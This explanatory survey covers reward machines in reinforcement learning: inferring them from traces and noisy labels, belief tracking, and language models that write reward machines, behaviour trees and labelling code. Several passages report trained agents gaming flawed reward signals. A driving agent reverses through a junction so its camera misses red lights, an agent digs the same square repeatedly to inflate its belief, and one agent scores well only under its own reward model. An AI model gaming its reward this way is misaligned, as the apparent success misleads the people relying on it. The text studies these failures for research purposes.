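If a reward machine remembers everything that helps predict the next observation and reward, a policy that is optimal given the current observation and machine state is also optimal for the whole problem. With enough data, any such machine within the size limit gets the best possible score. But a machine can also get that score without remembering everything that helps, because the score depends only on which labels are possible and not on how likely they are.

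The agent begins with random actions, infers a machine from the traces, and then starts learning a policy. When it observes a label that the machine had ruled out, it adds the trace to its collection and searches again. If the search finds a better machine, the agent discards its policy and learns a new one from scratch. QRM needs a correction because an experience that is possible in one machine state may be impossible in another. For example, an agent that finds a cookie in the green room should not use this experience to update the values for "cookie in the blue room". The researchers block such updates when the label has never occurred in that machine state, but they describe this as only a partial fix.

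They compared search methods on 120 inference problems, with a ten-minute limit for each. Exact solvers did best on small sets of traces. On large sets, a simple search that changed one transition at a time and restarted when it got stuck found better machines. In the cookie task and two others with the same rooms, agents that learned a machine significantly outperformed three standard deep learning methods that used recurrent neural networks as memory. The version with QRM learned faster than the one with an ordinary deep Q-network, but was less stable.

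### Learning without seeing rewards

Both methods need an agent that acts and receives rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) instead infers the machine from the behaviour of an expert who already acts optimally, without observing the rewards or the expert's machine state. If the expert turns left in a corridor before collecting coffee and right in the same corridor afterwards, the observer can conclude that the two histories led to different machine states.

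*Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, the 2024 paper that criticized hand-written feature detectors, learns the relevant events together with the reward machine from camera images of demonstrations, so nobody has to list the events beforehand. The other methods in this section still depend on labels that people define, and most require those labels to be correct.

### What wrong labels do

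Suppose the coffee detector sometimes fails. In one episode the agent goes to the office without coffee and receives 0. In another it collects coffee, the detector misses it, and the agent receives 1 at the office. Both traces contain the single label "office", but the rewards differ. A deterministic machine always gives the same rewards for the same sequence of labels, so no machine of any size fits both traces. JIRP's SAT search would keep trying larger machines without ever finding one that fits. Errors that cause no outright contradiction are also harmful, because the program adds states to explain events that never happened.

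Even an agent that has the right machine can lose its place in it. One remedy is to keep a belief over machine states, a probability for each state, in place of a single current state. If $b(u)$ is the current belief and $P(\ell)$ the probability that the true label is $\ell$, the new belief is

$$b'(u') = \sum_{u,\,\ell\,:\,\delta_u(u,\ell)=u'} b(u)\,P(\ell)$$

Parac and colleagues work through an example with a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Only 2 of the 108 squares have coffee. In 10,800 visits to random squares, the sensor would correctly detect coffee 198 times and raise 106 false alarms, so the probability that a detection is right is only 198/304, or 0.65. After a detection, an agent that was sure it had no coffee therefore assigns a probability of 0.35 to "no coffee yet" and 0.65 to "has coffee".

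### When the belief itself goes wrong

This update treats every reading as new evidence, though often it isn't. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, including Toro Icarte, 2024) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot but cannot tell gold from pyrite. The robot believes a certain square has a 0.3 probability of holding gold. After it digs there twice, the update puts the probability that it has gold at $1-0.7^2 = 0.51$, and after ten times at 0.97. The true probability is still 0.3, because the square either holds gold or does not, however often the robot digs there.

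Li and colleagues compared three ways to track the machine state when a person supplies the machine:

- accept the most likely label at each step and follow the machine as if it were certain;
- update a belief as above, treating each reading as independent;
- train a model to estimate the machine state from everything the agent has observed so far.

Agents exploited the weaknesses of the first two methods. In a mining task, the agent using the first method dug at a pyrite square that it thought was 60% likely to hold gold, then went straight to the depot. The agent using the second dug in the same places repeatedly. In a driving task, the first agent reversed through a junction so that its forward-facing camera could not see the traffic light. Because the light was red less than half the time, the agent always assumed that it had not run a red light. In a cleaning task, the second agent stayed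 outside the kitchen. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent's belief that all of them were done moved closer to 1 with every step it waited.

The third kind of agent dug at several different squares, waited for the green light and cleaned the kitchen. In all four test environments it did about as well as an agent with perfect labels, while agents that had memory but no reward machine made little progress. But it needs the true rewards during training, as well as training data with the correct machine states. In each of the three larger environments, this data came from 2,000 labelled episodes. Li and colleagues warn that such data may be hard to collect for events that rarely happen.

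### Inferring a machine from noisy labels

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) combines a belief about which events occurred with inference of the machine, for an agent that is given neither a machine nor reliable labels. The method, Prob-IRM, generates several possible versions of each episode. If a sensor reading is 90% likely to be right, the event appears in about nine of ten versions. An inference program then looks for a simple machine, with a penalty for every version the machine fails to explain. Two contradictory versions no longer block the search, because the program can leave the less common one unexplained.

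A single counterexample can no longer trigger a new search, since it may be a sensor error. Instead, the agent compares its belief at the end of each episode with the actual outcome, and infers a new machine when the average mismatch is too large. This requires the agent to know how reliable its sensors are, and to know for certain whether it succeeded, failed or ran out of time.

Parać and colleagues tested three office tasks, first adding noise only to the sensor for the first event the agent needed (or the first two, if their order did not matter). Noisy readings were correct with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. Agents with inferred machines often did as well as agents with hand-written ones after a similar number of episodes, except at the highest noise level in a task with coffee and mail, and at the two highest levels in a task that required visiting four locations in order. When all the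 sensors in the coffee task were noisy, runs at 0.5 did not finish within 24 hours, and the researchers put the practical limit at about 0.75.

The 2026 successor by Parac and colleagues replaced the tables of Q-values with neural networks and added a continuous environment in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls in the right order. With sensor readings that were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, Prob-IRM solved all three ball tasks and performed nearly as well as agents given hand-written reward machines. It also solved the office tasks, except that its results on the four-location task fell at 80%. The researchers attribute this drop to one especially difficult set of maps. An earlier inference method that assumes correct labels solved the office tasks without noise but did much worse with noise.

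In one test, the inferred machine outperformed the hand-written one. The hand-written machine for the coffee task had a direct transition from start to finish for cases where coffee and office occurred at the same step. When all sensors were noisy, each step slightly increased the belief that this transition had occurred, until some episodes ended too early. With the inferred machine, that belief grew more slowly.

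Longer tasks remain a problem. At 80% reliability, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. The inference program needs some traces without errors, and these become rarer as tasks get longer. If each event has an 80% chance of being reported correctly, all three reports are correct in about half of the successful episodes, and all five in about a third. False alarms reduce these fractions further. Inference also takes up more of the running time. For the four-location task at 80%, it took 27% on average and 75% in the worst case, compared with less than 1% for the coffee task.

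Because Prob-IRM can leave traces unexplained, it also lacks the convergence guarantee of methods that have to explain every trace. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which reaching either A or B earns the reward. If the program penalizes an extra transition more than leaving the rarer kind of trace unexplained, it can switch forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B, even with perfect sensors. They consider this unlikely in practice, because each switch takes more contradictory traces than the last.

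## Can language models write reward machines and recognise the events in them?

Language models can usually write a correct reward machine for a short task described in plain words. Models that read images can recognise many of the events in it, but recognition is less reliable than writing. The closest attempt to turn a sentence into a policy that works from camera images still used machines written by experts to train the policies.

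### Advice that the learner can discard

An agent running JIRP starts without knowing which events earn a reward, even in a task like driving, where the rules are common knowledge. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues took that knowledge from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. Three of them, Zhe Xu, Daniel Neider and Ufuk Topcu, had also worked on JIRP.

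In their example, a simulated car must turn right at an intersection when the light is green and no car or pedestrian is in the way, and then reach a second intersection. The researchers told GPT-3.5 to answer as an expert in American traffic rules and asked it how to turn right. They then prompted it to match each step of its answer to events that the labelling function can detect, and to list states and transitions. These form an automaton that accepts some sequences of labels and rejects the others.

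This automaton marks which sequences could earn a reward but does not give rewards itself. The advice is compatible with the true reward machine if it accepts every sequence that ends in a positive reward, even if it also accepts sequences that don't. The learner then infers a reward machine as JIRP does, but has fewer candidates to consider because the machine must also never reward a sequence that the advice rejects.

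GPT-3.5 sometimes gave bad advice. In the second case study, several routes led to the destination, but the automaton it produced required passing through one particular intersection. When the method, LARL-RM, finds a rewarded trace that the automaton rejects, it adds the trace to the prompt and requests a new automaton. Here the new one no longer required the intersection. Once a fixed budget for these requests runs out, the learner drops any advice that its traces have contradicted and continues without further requests, so the convergence proof holds even if every answer from the language model is wrong.

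The proof also requires much shorter episodes than JIRP's. For the 9×12 office grid, with a true machine of four states and advice of at most five states, 5,400 steps are enough, compared with more than $10^{33}$ for JIRP. The argument comes from earlier work on advice from human experts, so this improvement is not due to the language model.

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report that the advice sped up convergence by 30%. They ran each of the two case studies five times and compared the method with the same learner without advice. In the first case study, incompatible advice could make learning slower than no advice if the method did not revise it. The car had perfect labels throughout.

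### Writing the machine and the labelling code

In *ARM-FM*, Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave the language model more to do. One co-author, Cyrus Neary, had developed projections for teams. A generator model, GPT-4o in most experiments, receives a description of the task and a picture of the environment. It writes a reward machine, Python code that serves as the labelling function, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". Over several rounds, a critic model checks for mistakes and the generator revises its work. A person can replace the critic in any round.

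The instructions let the agent reuse what it has learned. Basic QRM keeps separate Q-values for each machine state, so practice with a red key in one task does not help with a blue key in another. ARM-FM converts each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A single policy network receives the current machine state's embedding and the agent's observation of the environment. The instructions for the red and blue keys have similar embeddings, so the network can treat them similarly.

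The researchers tested this in several simulated worlds, with three runs of each experiment:

- In MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with keys and locked doors, the agent solved three long tasks almost perfectly. A standard deep Q-network, the same network with a curiosity bonus, and a language model acting directly all failed to make progress.
- In a Minecraft-like 3D world, the agent consistently learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. The same learning algorithm without the machine made minimal progress.
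- In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the generated machine raised the success rate on most tasks.

Apart from the curiosity bonus, the learners without a machine received a reward only for finishing the task. The comparisons therefore show that the generated machines were useful, but not that they were as good as machines written by hand.

In a fourth grid world, one network learned up to ten tasks at once. It kept a high success rate only when given both the machine's rewards and the embeddings. After training on two tasks, an agent solved a third without further training, using a new machine whose sub-tasks resembled the ones it had practised. This demonstrated new combinations of sub-tasks within the same world, and the researchers do not claim that the skills transfer to a different kind of environment.

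People still corrected some of the machines. In one MiniGrid task, the first version did not account for the agent dropping the key. After a person pointed this out, the generator added a transition back to the previous state with a reward of −0.1. This cancels the 0.1 for picking the key up, so the agent cannot gain reward by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. In another task, a person asked for more intermediate rewards, such as one for entering a new room. A person also rescaled the rewards in all the Meta-World tasks, because the arm tended to grasp the object and never move it to its target.

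Castanyer and colleagues tested how often open models of various sizes wrote correct reward machines for 1,000 grid tasks without human help. Larger models were correct more often, and some wrote reward machines better than they wrote labelling code. Another language model graded the results, so the trend is more trustworthy than any individual score.

### Learning labels from annotated examples

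Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) object in *RM-VLM* that ARM-FM builds its labelling functions from the environment's source code, which a physical robot looking at a drawer through a camera doesn't have. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) had already tried learning the labels from data in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*. In their method, people write the reward machine and choose its vocabulary, and a neural network learns from annotated episodes to predict when each fact holds. The agent then trains on new tasks with rewards it computes from its own predicted labels, and never sees the true ones.

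Even when the labels are correct, an agent gets little reward to learn from if the events are rare. A robot arm that moves at random would almost never open a drawer, and so would almost never receive a reward. The researchers therefore also trained value functions that estimate how close the agent is to making each fact true or false. Their grid world has five facts: red, green, blue, triangle and circle. These can be combined into $2^{32}$ (about four billion) logical conditions, but the method needs only ten value functions, two for each fact. It takes the lower of two values for "and" and the higher for "or". If the value for "red" is 0.9 and the value for "triangle" is 0.8, the estimate for "red triangle" is 0.8.

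This estimate, written $V_\varphi(s)$ for a condition $\varphi$, then gives the value of being in environment state $s$ and machine state $u$:

$$V(s,u) \approx \max_{(u,\,u',\,\varphi,\,r)} V_\varphi(s)\,\big[r + \gamma\, v(u')\big]$$

The maximum runs over the transitions out of $u$. Each transition has a condition $\varphi$, a reward $r$ and a next state $u'$, and $v(u')$ is a rough value for $u'$ that ignores where the agent is. The agent receives a bonus when $V$ rises and a penalty when it falls, in a form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The estimate can be too optimistic, for example when a red circle and a green triangle are both close by but the only red triangle is far away.

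On three grid tasks, the agents succeeded in 94% to 100% of episodes according to the true labels, averaged over five runs. Networks that learned to predict rewards for whole tasks, or to imitate whole episodes, almost always failed. The contrast was sharper in a simulation with a robot arm, two drawers and three boxes. No annotated episode involved more than one box, yet the agent learned to pick up all three in order. Without the bonuses, it learned nothing. One of the comparison agents learned behaviour that scored highly under its own reward model but earned almost nothing under the true labels.

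Li and colleagues generated the annotations with a hand-written labelling function in place of human annotators, so their experiments did not test how well the method handles human mistakes.

### Labels from a vision-language model

Parac, Ardon and colleagues replaced most of the annotation with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. In their method, a language model uses the task and a description of the environment to list the relevant events and write the reward machine. The vision-language model then labels when each event occurs in recorded episodes. The reward machine tracks progress through the task, so the vision-language model doesn't have to assess it.

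The reports contain errors, so the agent keeps a belief over machine states. The researchers added information about which labels are plausible in each state. If $\tilde\ell$ is the reported label and $\ell$ a possible true label, the new belief is

$$b'(u') \propto \sum_{u,\,\ell\,:\,\delta_u(u,\ell)=u'} b(u)\,P(\ell \mid u)\,P(\tilde\ell \mid \ell)$$

Suppose the model reports "drawer open" for 90% of open drawers and 10% of closed ones. If the agent knows the drawer is unlocked and has a 20% chance of being open, a report of "open" raises that probability to $0.18/(0.18+0.08)$, or 0.69. If the agent is sure the drawer is still locked, the same report leaves the probability at zero, because a locked drawer cannot be open. People still have to label a small set of episodes to estimate the error rates.

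The language model wrote ten reward machines for each of 12 tasks. Of these 120 machines, 114 gave the same rewards as the expert's machine for every sequence of labels, and the other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 machines were correct.

The researchers then trained policies from recorded images in a grid world, a 3D world and a simulated robot scene. Their method outperformed three baselines without reward machines on all 12 tasks. One baseline imitated the recorded behaviour, and the other two asked the vision-language model to judge progress or success on the whole task. The robot results, averaged over five runs, show how much depended on the labels:

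| Robot task | Best baseline | Labels taken as correct | Belief without plausibility information | Full belief | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

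The full belief made up for the labelling errors on every task except closing and locking. Only that task requires the model to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, which it did least reliably. In the other two worlds, the labels were accurate enough that all the methods of tracking the machine state performed about equally well.

However, the researchers did all of this policy training with events, machines and plausibility information written by experts. They tested the generated machines separately, so they did not test the full chain from sentence to policy, though the 114 matches suggest that it would often work. The expert-written machines also gave the method an advantage over the two baselines that judged the whole task, because those baselines had only the task sentence.

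### The case for behaviour trees

Language models may do better to write behaviour trees than reward machines, as Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks*. Engineers use behaviour trees to control robots. At every step, the program goes through the tree from the root and checks which sub-tasks have succeeded, have failed or are still running. In the paper's version, the agent gains a reward when it completes a sub-task and loses it if the sub-task comes undone, for example when a robot drops a block. The tree also limits the available actions, so an agent standing next to a door can turn or use the door but cannot walk away.

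GPT-5 wrote the conditions for each sub-task, and a logic solver checked them against a model of the environment. In one case, GPT-5 defined "door opened" as "the door's state is open". The solver found that this condition was no longer true when the agent stood in the doorway, because the environment stopped listing the door's state. GPT-5 corrected the condition when given the failure.

The argument for modularity is that it makes tasks easier to extend. When an agent can lose progress, a reward machine needs transitions back to earlier stages, like the one for the dropped key. Adding a tenth sub-task may therefore require a transition back to each of the nine before it, while a tree needs only one more branch of fixed size. For short tasks, the tree is larger because its leaves are themselves small reward machines. With three sub-tasks, it had 18 machine states and 36 transitions, while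 a comparable hierarchy of reward machines had 13 and 24.

Potteiger and colleagues did not train any agent with an ordinary reward machine, but their experiments, with four runs each, support the two features they added. In the hardest grid task, limiting the actions raised average success from at most 70% to at least 80%. In a block-moving task, agents that could lose and regain rewards succeeded more than 60% of the time, while agents rewarded only once per sub-task almost always failed. A reward machine can also take back rewards, so the second result does not favour trees over reward machines.

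### Language models as the agents

In all of these experiments, the agent that learned by trial and error was a separate policy in a simulated world. It followed instructions in the sense that a machine, a tree or an embedding specified its next sub-task. Training a chat model to follow written instructions is a different problem, in which the language model is itself the agent. Its actions are words or calls to software tools, and its reward usually comes from a person, another model or an automatic check of its answer.

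Published uses of reward machines in that kind of training appear to be rare. The nearest case is Allchin (2026), *When Does Reward Teach State?*, which hides the automaton and tests whether an agent that sees only the final reward works out the state of the task. In one version, a binary number grows by one digit per step, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the final number is divisible by 7. The agent chooses some digits and the rest are random, so it has to keep track of the remainder.

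Most of the experiments used small recurrent networks, which often failed to learn the hidden state. They failed especially often on automata in which no input leads two different states to the same next state, so the network can never safely forget the past. The networks failed on 86 of 103 such automata. Extra rewards computed from the true state helped on two simple counting tasks, about as much as training the network to predict the state directly.

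Allchin also ran a preliminary check on Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from 2024. The three-billion-parameter version played eight-step episodes of the divisibility task, with arbitrary symbols for the digits, no explanation of the rule and no written reasoning. In five of six runs it reached 95% or more of the best possible reward, but it never stayed there, and four of those runs then fell below random play. In two collapsed runs that Allchin examined, a simple classifier could still predict the remainder from the model's internal activity well above chance, so the model had apparently kept the information but no longer acted on it. The test didn't include a reward machine, so it is unknown whether one would have prevented the collapse.

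*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small finite-state machines from records of what language-model agents did. These machines help predict an agent's next step or its failure, and can stop a run early, but unlike reward machines they do not supply training rewards. *CM2* (2026) does train a tool-using language model with structured rewards, based on yes-or-no criteria for the desired behaviour in each turn of a conversation. The resulting model scored 8 to 12 points higher on three benchmarks than one trained only on examples. The criteria resemble the events in a label, but the reward comes from a checklist instead of an automaton.
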